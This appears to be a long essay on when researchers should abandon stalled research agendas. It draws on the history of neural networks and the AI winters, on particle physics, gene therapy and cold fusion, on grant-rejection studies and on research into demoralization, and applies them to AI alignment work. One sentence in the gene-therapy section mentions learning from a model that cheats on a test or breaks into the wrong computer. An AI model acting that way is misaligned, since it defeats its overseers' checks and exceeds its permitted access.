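He dated his loss of enthusiasm to about 1965 or 1966, when he remembered Hoff leaving to join Intel. Intel did not exist until 1968, so his recollection, more than twenty years later, was wrong about when Hoff joined. But he had published on adaptive antennas by 1967, which supports his account of when he changed direction.

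### The Stanford Research Institute group

Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built a neural network machine called Minos. *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, a summary from SRI, lists cheap, fast adjustable weights and successful applications to some weather-prediction problems among the programme's achievements.

By the mid-1960s, though, the money was running out and each improvement was harder to get than the last. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, had made little progress in training more than one layer. He still thought neural networks would be useful one day, but he felt that the group had gone about as far as it could and concluded that he should stop.

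The group was also impressed by a rival approach, symbolic AI, in which researchers write programs that manipulate explicit descriptions and rules. Larry Roberts had designed a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that turned pictures into line drawings and compared them with stored descriptions of simple blocks. SRI hired Bertram Raphael from MIT to teach the group LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. For three or four months, 15 to 25 people met once or twice a week to choose a new project. They decided to build a mobile robot, later named Shakey.

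They then spent one and a half to two years persuading the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for it. Rosen recalled that some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew that the group had worked on them. Their past work therefore made it harder to move into the field that had prevailed, even though they had changed their minds.

### Rosenblatt's last projects

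Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, though an outsider could easily have thought he had moved on, because he also tried to transfer memories between rats and worked on detecting planets around other stars by measuring light. Until his final years he was building a perceptron called Tobermory, after a cat in a short story by Saki. It was supposed to see a mouse, hear it squeak and say out loud what it was. Richard O'Brien, a senior colleague at Cornell University, remembered its hardware filling a large room. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

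People who knew Rosenblatt disagreed about how much funding he had received. At a memorial that month, O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield amendment, a law that restricted Pentagon funding to research with direct military relevance. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at Rosenblatt's main funder, the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office had funds "at the level of" $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never obtained ARPA money, and Denicoff thought this was because he did not promise a large practical pay-off.

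The amendment applied to the Pentagon's 1970 budget, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. The amendment may have cut off what funding he had left, but it can't explain his earlier difficulties. More money might not have helped much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the same office, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

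Denicoff believed that any funding programme yields 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years, and he had often heard researchers insist that they needed just one more year. His figures were a guess from long experience. A funder who followed his theory strictly would have stopped paying for neural networks long before they succeeded.

### *Perceptrons* and its reception

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved mathematically that single-layer perceptrons had severe difficulty with certain tasks. One was parity, which means telling whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even. For two points, this is the "exclusive or" problem. Another was connectedness, which means telling whether a figure is in one piece.

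Minsky and Papert had not proved the same limits for perceptrons with several layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the work to these would be "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that they had mistaken a temporary handhold for the final structure.

Widrow and the SRI group had stopped working on neural networks before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, contrary to the usual story that the book proved the networks were hopeless and researchers then abandoned them. Minsky supported the usual story in 1981, when he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Widrow thought the proofs were largely irrelevant, because his group had been working on much more complicated networks.

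The book's arguments may still have influenced people before it came out. Minsky had published some of his main criticisms in 1961, he had advised SRI as a consultant, and Raphael was his former student. Early neural network researchers confirmed to Olazaran that many of the points had affected the field by the mid-1960s. It is therefore reasonable to think that Minsky, though not the book itself, helped end the SRI programme.

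Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official version, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an established field with its own funding and authority. On this view, symbolic AI had become powerful enough for its interpretation to prevail, even though the mathematics did not force anyone to give up on neural networks in general.

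In his thesis he went further and argued that one side's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy, so it can't be the cause. His own interviews are hard to reconcile with this. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson all named the same unsolved technical problem, and Widrow left for signal processing, not for symbolic AI. The lack of a training rule seems to have been enough to make him stop. At SRI the rival programme and the shortage of money also mattered, and they largely explain why the group ended up in robotics. Symbolic AI probably had its greatest influence on people who were not yet in the field, since it made an unsolved problem look insoluble. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), which covers the winters more generally, also concludes that mathematical limits made the approaches vulnerable but did not cause the winters by themselves.

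Papert retold the standard version as a fairy tale in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert), in which two sister sciences compete for the favour of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name). He was partly making fun of it, but he also admitted that he and Minsky had been motivated in part by seeing money and effort wasted on neural networks. He stressed that more than half of the book was favourable to perceptrons, and Minsky reportedly said in the same year that he regretted the book's chilling effect. Neural networks were back in fashion by then, which gave both men good reason to describe the book differently. What participants say about why a field emptied therefore depends a lot on when they are asked.

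### The Lighthill report and the first winter

Symbolic AI soon ran into trouble too. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. He reported in 1973 that no part of it had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in *NLP Meets the World*, 2025). The British government ended support for AI research at most universities on the basis of his report. A report by a study group for the US Defense Department was also extremely negative, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) attributes sharp funding cuts in both countries to the two reports.

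In the United States, however, the growth of science funding had slowed from about 1965. A critical official report on machine translation in 1966 led the government to cut that work sharply, and the Mansfield amendment followed. American officials who read Lighthill in 1973 were already demanding practical results, and his report gave them another reason to cut programmes that had not produced any.

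Robotics suffered badly, and ARPA stopped funding Shakey. Rosen's group had left one stalled field, and within about a decade it lost its funding in the new one. Someone comparing the value of staying with the value of leaving should therefore be unsure about both, because the more promising field may also disappoint.

Lighthill was kinder to some work that resembled neural networks. One of his three main categories was using computers to study the nervous system, which he thought could succeed if it stayed close to psychology and neurobiology. Researchers in Britain could still present such work as a respectable part of brain science after American funders had lost interest in it as AI.

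### The collapse of expert systems

The second winter followed a commercial boom. Between 1980 and 1987, companies adopted many expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, for example to diagnose a disease. In October 1981, Japan launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $850 million computer programme with a strong emphasis on AI. The US government responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

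The systems often failed in situations their rules did not cover, and they were expensive to maintain and hard to update. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) reports that the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and that Japan later stopped funding the Fifth Generation project because it had not met its goals. It also reports that researchers who had been through the backlash of the 1970s were sceptical of the boom from the start.

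*NLP Meets the World* summarises James Hendler's account of the 1980s, in which he argued that academic AI researchers "disowned" expert systems despite their success in industry and preferred topics where there had been less progress. The field so got little credit for its most useful product. In his view, the first winter also helped to cause the second, through the government cuts of the 1970s.

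Spending during the boom does not show how many people left afterwards, or why. Strategic Computing continued for six years after the hardware market collapsed, so public funding did not disappear all at once. Conference attendance or society membership would fall whether a company closed its AI department or a researcher lost faith in the work.

### How some neural network researchers continued

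Olazaran names twelve people who worked on neural networks or related topics in the 1970s, and says that his list is incomplete. Five were in Europe, including Geoffrey Hinton and Teuvo Kohonen, five in the United States and two in Japan. The work had shifted noticeably towards Europe since the early 1960s.

Many of them moved closer to other sciences. David Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg modelled how nerve connections form orderly maps. Kohonen, Willshaw and James Anderson studied associative memory, in which a network recalls a whole pattern from part of it. Such work could interest neuroscientists and psychologists even if it never led to an intelligent machine, so these researchers had another audience when AI funders were not interested.

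Those who stayed mostly worked alone or in small groups, which needed little money. The Office of Naval Research had a reputation for funding university scientists without asking for quick applications, and it kept paying for small projects by Rosenblatt, though not for the large perceptrons he wanted to build. A secure post also helped. Stephen Grossberg did neural network research as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, despite what he later described as "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

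Even so, some people with good positions changed their minds. David Marr published neural network research between 1969 and 1971, then moved to machine vision within symbolic AI. He wrote that he had gradually realized in the early 1970s that the study of neurons was missing "something important". This was a clear case of disillusionment, because he gave an intellectual reason for the change and kept working on perception.

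In the 1980s, computers became much cheaper and more powerful, and researchers began to train networks with several layers using back-propagation, which works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how each weight in the network should change. Funders also returned. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that DARPA planned a two-year "seed grant" programme after a study it had commissioned recommended more money for neural networks over the next eight years.

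Widrow also returned and became a leading member of the new neural network community. He had spent about two decades on useful engineering and had lost little by leaving. Mind Matters' *A Pioneer Ahead of His Time* (2026) reports that he died in September 2025, aged 95. Neural networks had come to dominate AI by then.

The revival of neural networks could take twenty years because nothing terrible would happen if it came late. An alignment researcher with short timelines can't safely count on a similar revival coming in time.

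### Approaches that did not come back

Using the revival of neural networks to argue that people should never give up on a stalled approach would be survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that succeeded. Neural networks are famous because they came back, and historians interview the people who persisted with them for the same reason.

If researchers abandon ten approaches and each has an independent 10% chance of recovering, the chance that at least one recovers is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A comeback is therefore likely even if nine out of ten people who persist with an abandoned approach will be disappointed.

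Other approaches from the same decades did not recover in this way. Analog computers, which represent numbers by continuous voltages, had lost most of their customers to digital machines by about 1965 and never regained their former place. Expert systems survive in some products but are no longer the leading approach to AI. Computers built specially to run LISP disappeared from the market. Some people presumably stayed loyal to each of these for years, but few historians have asked them why.

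Rosenblatt persisted with both perceptrons and memory transfer in rats, and in the late 1960s he had no sure way of knowing which would matter. The later success of neural networks vindicated his general idea about perceptrons after his death. Biologists never accepted that one rat could acquire another's memories from an extract of its brain.

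## What exits from other stalled fields show

Outcomes varied across three fields other than neural networks. Gene therapy recovered from a disaster, cold fusion never recovered, and the outcome for particle physics is not yet known. Two large studies of biomedical scientists measured what happens to people after a setback and to a field after it loses a leader.

### Particle physics since 2012

In July 2012 physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, announced that they had found the Higgs boson. It was the last missing piece of the Standard Model, the equations that describe the 25 known elementary particles. Many physicists had expected the LHC to find other new particles too. The Higgs is puzzlingly light compared with the energy scale at which quantum gravity matters, and the favoured explanation required extra particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs (Wolchover,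 2026, *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*). The LHC should have had enough energy to make them, but none appeared. As its measurements have become more precise, they have matched the Standard Model even better.

The LHC's failure to find the expected particles undermined the standard argument about where to look, and nobody has an equally convincing replacement. New particles could be up to a million billion times heavier than any the LHC can make. CERN's physicists want to build a 91-kilometre ring, but member countries will not formally approve it before 2028. American physicists hope to complement it with a collider for muons, which are like electrons but heavier. The muon collider would take about 30 years to develop and build, and they still have to work out how to do it for $10–20 billion.

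Adam Falkowski, a particle physicist in Paris, predicted in 2012 that jobs would steadily disappear and that particle physicists would "die out naturally". He told Wolchover that he had since watched talented postdocs switch to other research or take jobs in data science. He now studies scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities of different particle interactions. Theorists in this area can make progress without a new collider because they look for geometric patterns in the mathematics.

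Jared Kaplan helped open up that line of research as a graduate student, but left physics in 2019 to work on AI and later co-founded Anthropic. He said he left because of the promise of AI, which he thought might advance faster than almost any science in history. In the four-factor model, his alternative had improved. He may also have come to think less of physics, but the reason he gave doesn't depend on that.

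Surveys can't easily separate people who have lost faith in physics from people who can't afford to stay. According to Times Higher Education's *UK physics postdocs ‘planning for alternative employment’* (2026), only 11% of early-career physicists surveyed after a series of funding cuts were preparing for a research career in the UK. Feder's *Young scientists in US reconsider their future* (2026) links similar doubts to uncertainty about funding and visas. An earlier European survey, *Results of the 2022 ECFA Early-Career Researchers Panel survey on career prospects* (2024), collected 759 responses, all from people working in academic particle physics, so it missed those who had already left.

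Some physicists have gone to AI companies. *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that OpenAI has hired specialists in black holes and string theory, and that four AI companies employ more than 80 current and former professors from several disciplines. The companies offer salaries and computing power that universities can't match.

People who stayed in particle physics often have reasons that don't depend on finding a heavy new particle. Matt Strassler, affiliated with Harvard, thinks signs of lighter particles could still be hidden in the LHC's data. Michelangelo Mangano of CERN thinks the Standard Model's own predictions are worth exploring, since some are hard to calculate. Cari Cesarotti, a postdoc at CERN, was told as a student that the field was dead and still has no permanent job. She thinks such talk is self-fulfilling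 because it drives away the people who might have solved the problem.

The experiments have gone more than 13 years without a discovery, which supports Falkowski's view of them, though one new particle could overturn it. Kaplan's choice is easier to judge because he wanted to work on something that would advance quickly, and AI has done so, whatever happens in physics.

### Gene therapy after 1999

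Gene therapy usually uses a modified virus to give a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene. When trials began around 1990, some people expected it to treat single-gene diseases within ten years, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*.

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a metabolic disease, joined a gene therapy trial in which doctors infused a viral vector into his liver. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, several of his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion. Researchers had considered this type of vector reasonably safe, but *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests.

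In other trials, gene therapy worked for children born with severe immune deficiencies, but five patients then developed leukaemia and one of them died. The vector had inserted its gene into the patients' DNA near a gene that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration halted all trials that used this family of vectors in blood stem cells, and it eased the ban that April. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, a review written before the field recovered, recounts the ban and reports little progress since 1990.

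Reviews disagree about how much these cases affected development. *Biological Barriers* says that they practically halted it, while *Gene therapy* says only that they slowed it. Even a complete halt would not show how many people left, because a laboratory can keep its staff after losing a trial.

Many of those who stayed worked on the vectors. James Wilson had led the institute that ran Gelsinger's trial, and US authorities barred him from leading trials on people for several years. His laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania later discovered new types of adeno-associated virus, a different and generally milder vector, and companies went on to use some of them in treatments. *Small populations, big impact* credits Gelsinger's death with making researchers reassess their assumptions and monitor trials better. In 2012 European regulators approved their first gene therapy, which used an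 adeno-associated virus to treat a rare metabolic disease. Gene therapies for various inherited diseases have since entered medical practice.

Anyone who left gene therapy in 2000 because they thought it could never work was too pessimistic. By 2003 it had helped children with immune deficiencies, and researchers could explain what had harmed some of those children, which gave the field a specific fault to fix. But someone who left because they thought useful treatments were more than ten years away was right, and may have done more good elsewhere in the meantime.

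### Cold fusion after 1989

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

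Physicists were suspicious because Fleischmann and Pons had reported far fewer neutrons than ordinary deuterium fusion produces for the same heat. Each reaction releases about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and about half the reactions emit a neutron. One watt of fusion heat should therefore come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone standing nearby.

Many laboratories tried the experiment within weeks. A group at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons but retracted the claim days later because its detector had been reacting to heat. Teams at Caltech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Britain's Harwell laboratory found no convincing sign of fusion. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive and recommended against a special research programme. Most of the researchers who had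 tried the experiment returned to their previous work. They had spent only weeks or months on cold fusion and still had careers in chemistry or physics, so they lost very little by leaving.

Toyota funded Fleischmann and Pons to continue their work at a laboratory in France during the 1990s, and a small community still studies cold fusion. Its members have often argued that failed experiments did not get enough deuterium into the palladium. This could be true, but it makes the claim much harder to test. If a real effect should appear in half of all careful experiments, the chance of five failures in a row is only 3% (0.5⁵). If it should appear in only one in ten, the chance is 59% (0.9⁵), so five failures are only weak evidence against it.

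Leaving cold fusion research looks right more than 35 years later. From 2015, Google funded about 30 researchers, including Curtis Berlinguette, to search for cold fusion again, and they reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it. Their search also shows why it can be safe for most people to leave a field. If cold fusion had been real, a small group could have discovered the mistake decades later without thousands of researchers having stayed.

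### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

The people who left these fields may have differed from those who stayed in ability or determination, which makes it hard to tell what leaving or staying did to them. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared scientists who were much more alike. All were junior researchers who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for a standard grant, worth on average $1.3 million over five years. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH mostly funds those above a cut-off. The study compared 561 people who scored just above the cut-off with 623 who scored just below it. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures, including earlier publications and citations.

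Narrowly missing NIH funding added an estimated 12.6 percentage points to the chance that a researcher would disappear permanently from the NIH system within ten years, or about one person in eight. The rejection was weak evidence about the quality of their research, because equally good applicants had been funded. But some probably left because they needed the money, and some may have continued in science elsewhere, so the figure does not measure how many gave up in discouragement.

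Over the next five years, those who remained published about as many papers as the narrow winners, even though they received on average $290,000 less from the NIH. Of their papers, 16.1% were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

Selection could explain this result, since the weaker near-miss researchers might have left, raising the average of the rest without anyone improving. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained. They removed winners who had many publications but few highly cited ones, which raised the success rate of the remaining winners. The near-miss group still did better, so they concluded that selection could not explain the whole difference and that the setback itself had probably helped.

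*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a later study using data from six funders, casts doubt on this. According to one of its reviewers, the advantage seems to come from only one funder, the Austrian Science Fund. According to Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, the advantage is probably a selection effect, because unfunded researchers are more likely to apply again if their work goes well after the rejection.

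The removal test can miss selection of this kind. Suppose each group starts with 50 researchers whose papers have a 20% chance of being highly cited and 50 whose papers have a 10% chance. Among the winners, 15 of each type leave, so the remaining 70 average 15%. Among the near misses, 42 of the weaker type leave, so the remaining 58 average 18.6%. Removing another 12 winners of the weaker type makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' average only to 16.0%, so the near misses still look better even though nobody has improved.

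Wang and colleagues found no difference between the earlier records of the people who stayed in each group, but that comparison would not detect selection based on what happened later. They got the same result when they included everyone who was still publishing, which partly answers the objection. The finding that rejection drives people out is better supported than the claim that it strengthens those who remain.

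These results apply most directly to people like rmoehn, who left alignment after two grant-makers turned him down, though he had much less research experience than the NIH applicants and may not have narrowly missed funding. They are less relevant to someone like Nate Soares, who gave up a project after nearly four years and so had far more evidence about his research than a single rejection provides. Another reviewer of the six-funder study suggested, based on anecdotes, that some researchers take one rejection to mean the whole agency dislikes their work. An alignment researcher could make the same mistake by treating one funder's decision as a judgment on a whole research agenda.

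### When a leading scientist dies

A departure may also make room for other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It compared the 3,076 small subfields where they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a death, publications by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while those by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Former collaborators had done only a small part of the work, so total output hardly changed. The growth came mostly from outsiders who had not been very active in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators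 in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a scientist as prominent as those who died. The dead scientists had not usually kept newcomers out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on NIH funding panels and another three had edited journals. The increase came mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, so the study gives little reason to think a junior researcher's departure has the same effect.

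A scientist's death is not evidence that the field is hopeless, but an alignment leader who publicly gives hopelessness as the reason for resigning may deter newcomers. A leader who leaves technical work may also keep commenting on it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has done, so outsiders who were afraid to disagree with him still have that reason to hesitate.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics with its huge teams. Small theoretical agendas in alignment are probably similar enough for the comparison to be useful. In 2024 John Wentworth wanted physicists to form a community largely separate from existing alignment researchers, and the study gives some support to the idea that outsiders can revive a subject. The study is less helpful for research that requires access to a company's unreleased models,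 because an outsider with a good idea still can't run the experiment after the head of such a team leaves.

Replacement also takes time. It took about five years for the growth in outsiders' publications to fully offset the decline among collaborators.

### What changes when there is a deadline

Gene therapy won its first European approval 13 years after Gelsinger's death. Many alignment researchers think they may not have that long. Half of the MIRI researchers polled in 2023 expected AGI within about nine years. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, with a median of nine years, the chance that it has not arrived after 13 years is 0.5^(13/9), or about 37%. Even an agenda that was certain to recover as fast as gene therapy would therefore be too late nearly two times out of three. An agenda that took 20 years to recover, as neural networks did, would have only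 a 21% chance of being in time.

A deadline therefore weakens the case for waiting out a slow agenda, as Soares argued when he dropped MIRI's. Despite the pivot penalty, a researcher with short timelines has more reason than a physicist to change agendas quickly. But a deadline also makes leaving the whole field riskier. If everyone leaves alignment and the problem turns out to be hard, there may be no later generation to take it up, whereas a later generation could still return to particle physics.

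Comparing gene therapy with cold fusion is useful even on short timelines. Gene therapists could explain what had gone wrong and change the vector, while supporters of cold fusion never produced an effect that others could reliably measure. An alignment researcher can ask whether a failed method ever worked in a fair test, and whether anyone knows why it failed. Google DeepMind's team could name several defects in sparse autoencoders that better training might fix, which is a reason for someone to keep trying. Soares did not know why MIRI's project had failed, so he had no comparable defects to fix.

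Gene therapists also learned from failures that harmed a few patients and left everyone else able to respond. Alignment researchers can learn in the same way from a model that cheats on a test or breaks into the wrong computer, but not from a failure in which people lost control of AI altogether. Gene therapy's recovery supports persistence only where the failures researchers learn from come early and are small enough to survive.

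Kaplan thinks physicists face a kind of deadline too. He told Wolchover there is about a 50% chance that AI will mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years, and that if anyone builds a collider in ten years, AI will build it. If he is right, people can leave particle physics and AI can take up its questions. Alignment researchers may also be able to hand some of their work to AI, but they would first need good reason to trust that AI.

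## Telling justified pessimism from demoralization

Researchers on a stalled agenda usually have to decide whether to stay before anyone can know how it will turn out. Several years of failure may have given them good evidence that the agenda is hopeless, and may also have worn them down so much that they would feel hopeless about any agenda.

### What clinicians mean by demoralization

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank proposed the term "demoralization" after noticing that people who sought psychotherapy described their suffering in similar words, whatever their diagnosis. In *The Demoralization Construct in Clinical Practice and Research*, de Figueiredo (2026) writes that demoralization can begin when a stressful situation upsets someone's assumptions and expectations about the present and future. They come to see themselves as unable to do what the situation demands, which he calls "subjective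 incompetence". Without help, this can grow into helplessness, hopelessness and a sense of futility.

Clarke and Kissane's review *Demoralization* (2002) describes the condition in much the same way but treats hopelessness as its hallmark, while de Figueiredo chooses subjective incompetence. The difference matters for a researcher because hopelessness about an agenda might be an accurate estimate of its chances, whereas subjective incompetence is a belief about oneself. In the four-factor model, believing that the work can't be done lowers the estimate of *success*, while believing that one can't do it oneself lowers the estimate of *share*. When MIRI's project failed, Nate Soares left open whether the execution, the problem or the theory was to blame. A demoralized researcher will probably blame their own poor execution without checking whether the problem or the theory was at fault.

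Demoralization also differs from depression in that demoralized people can still feel pleasure, while depressed people typically cannot. De Figueiredo writes that people who are only demoralized are willing to act but don't know how, while people who are only depressed are less willing to act even when they can see a solution. *Depressive Spectrum Disorders in Cancer* adds that demoralized patients attribute their distress to something outside themselves and stay motivated. A demoralized researcher might therefore enjoy the weekend and come back on Monday wanting to solve alignment, but have no idea what to try.

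People can be demoralized, depressed, or both. *Suicide Risk in Glioblastoma Multiforme* cites a study of 430 cancer patients in which 21% were demoralized, but only 7% were demoralized and also had a mood or anxiety disorder. About two-thirds of the demoralized patients therefore had neither disorder. Someone who concludes that a colleague can't be demoralized because they are obviously not depressed may well be wrong.

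Most of these findings come from people with cancer, Parkinson's disease and other serious illnesses, so applying them to healthy researchers requires judgement. De Figueiredo says psychotherapy can reduce demoralization by replacing distorted views of oneself and one's situation with more realistic ones. But if an agenda really is failing, a realistic view may restore a researcher's self-confidence and still give them a good reason to leave.

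### Does low mood make people more accurate?

Some pessimists might reply that a low mood makes them better judges. Psychologists call this idea depressive realism. It goes back to a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, described in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, in which students chose on each trial whether to press a button that might turn on a light. When the button made no difference, mildly depressed students were better at recognising this, while the others systematically overestimated their control. *Moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, a review on LessWrong, notes that people often repeat the idea as settled science.

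A later meta-analysis, Moore and Fresco's *Depressive realism* (2012), combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found a much weaker overall effect of 0.07 standard deviations in favour of depressive realism. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more realistic than a randomly chosen non-depressed person only about 52% of the time.

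Someone who correctly judges that they have no control may just be pessimistic, since a person who always guesses low is right whenever the truth is low. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) found that psychiatric patients with major depression underestimated their control over a task when they had some. When they had none, they were less likely than other people to overestimate it, but largely because they thought they had received less reward.

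*Sadder ≠ Wiser*, published in 2022 by Dev, Moore and colleagues, reported a new, preregistered test. The researchers recruited 246 online workers and 134 students and measured their symptoms with questionnaires. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and then saw either a light or a black box. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, the researchers divided them into three groups. Two groups had no control over the light, which came on a quarter of the time for one and three-quarters of the time for the other. The third group had some control.

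Online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the researchers thought anxiety might explain this. Among the students, depression made little difference. Participants also estimated their own scores on an intelligence test, and depression did not reduce their overconfidence.

InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports a debate over whether the study by Dev and colleagues was a direct replication. They changed the original design by adding newer measures of bias and asking about perceived control during the task as well as at the end. One of their groups had some control, so a habit of guessing low would not have looked accurate in every group.

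Researchers therefore have no good reason to trust their judgement more because they are miserable. Dev and colleagues found no consistent bias in either direction, so their results also give colleagues little reason to dismiss a gloomy forecast because the forecaster is depressed. However, judging one's control over a light for 40 rounds is very different from judging a research agenda over several years.

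### How mood can change the evidence

The depressed patients in the 2010 study thought they had received less reward. A demoralized researcher could make a similar mistake by failing to count a result, which can greatly change an otherwise reasonable probability estimate.

Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being viable. A viable agenda produces a visible result in any given year with probability 0.4, and a dead one does so with probability 0.05, because even a bad idea occasionally seems to work. These numbers are invented. The chance of two barren years is 0.6² = 0.36 if the agenda is viable and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is dead. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is viable after two barren years is

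(0.3 × 0.36) / (0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.9025) ≈ 0.15

Now suppose that the second year did bring one partial result, of the kind these probabilities describe. If the researcher counts it, the chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

Two colleagues could start with the same numbers and do the arithmetic correctly, yet arrive at 15% and 68% only because they disagree about whether something that happened in the second year counts as a result. A tired researcher might call it a fluke, or think it would have come much sooner if the agenda were any good.

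One result is strong evidence that an agenda is viable, because a viable agenda is eight times as likely as a dead one to produce it. A year without a result is only about 1.6 times as likely if the agenda is dead, so it would take between four and five such years to cancel out one result. Researchers who record their failures more carefully than their successes are therefore neglecting the more informative evidence.

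Cheerful researchers can make the opposite mistake by counting weak results as progress. Suppose they accept any encouraging graph as a partial result, and that a viable agenda produces one with probability 0.6 each year and a dead one with probability 0.3. After one year without such a graph and one year with it, the chance that the agenda is viable is only about 33%. If they use the probabilities for the stricter kind of result, they will wrongly get 68%.

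Demoralization can also reduce how many results a researcher produces. In the button experiments, people with no control saw the light come on whether or not they pressed, but research produces results only if someone runs the experiments. If a researcher works at half speed and this halves the chance of a result in either case, two years without a result should lower the estimate only to about 22%. Lowering it to 15% would treat the researcher's own exhaustion as evidence against the agenda. The same correction applies if they work at full speed but overlook half of their results.

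These differences can decide whether someone leaves. Suppose a viable agenda has a one-in-three chance of solving its problem in time, so the researcher starts with the earlier figure of 0.1 for *success*. After two barren years, *success* is about 0.049 and staying is worth about 0.000012, slightly more than the outside job at 0.00001. A third barren year lowers the agenda's chance of being viable to 10% and the value of staying to 0.000008, so the researcher should leave. If they had counted the partial result, staying would have been worth about 0.000057 at the end of the second year, and it would still have been clearly better than leaving after another barren year.

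### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the question of when to quit

Philosophers of science have argued about how to judge a struggling line of research without relying on anyone's mood. Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that one failed prediction can't refute a theory, because scientists can always save its central ideas by changing some other assumption. He proposed judging the whole series of versions that share those central ideas, which he called a "research programme". A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its supporters only explain failures after they happen.

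Newton's theory of gravity was progressive in this sense. Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. In alignment research, a rough equivalent would be a method that correctly predicts how a new model will behave before anyone has tested it. A group's research would be degenerating if, after each new model, the group explained why its method hadn't worked.

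Lakatos also discussed a programme whose critics had excellent reasons to doubt it. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, which Prout's supporters blamed on impure samples. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas believed Prout was right when he began measuring atomic weights, but by 1860 his results had convinced him that the idea was an illusion. Half a century later, chemists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Stas had measured correctly, and everything he knew justified his pessimism, even though Prout was partly right.

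Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, objected in the same volume that scientists can't tell from these standards when to quit. A degenerating programme might recover, as neural networks later did, so a scientist can always decide to wait. Setting a time limit doesn't help, because when it runs out, the same reasoning would support waiting a little longer.

Lakatos largely accepted this. He thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme as long as one admitted how badly it was doing, and he expected journals and funders to withdraw their support. His distinction can therefore help a researcher judge the agenda's record honestly, but it doesn't settle how to spend the next three years, and a grant-maker may end the funding before the researcher decides.

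### Deciding in advance when to stop

Feyerabend was right that researchers cannot tell from an agenda's record when to leave it, but they can work out a date by comparing the agenda with their alternatives. In the invented example, another job became more valuable after the third year without a result, even though the agenda still had a 10% chance of being viable. A researcher who had worked this out at the start could have written down that they would leave after three years without a result.

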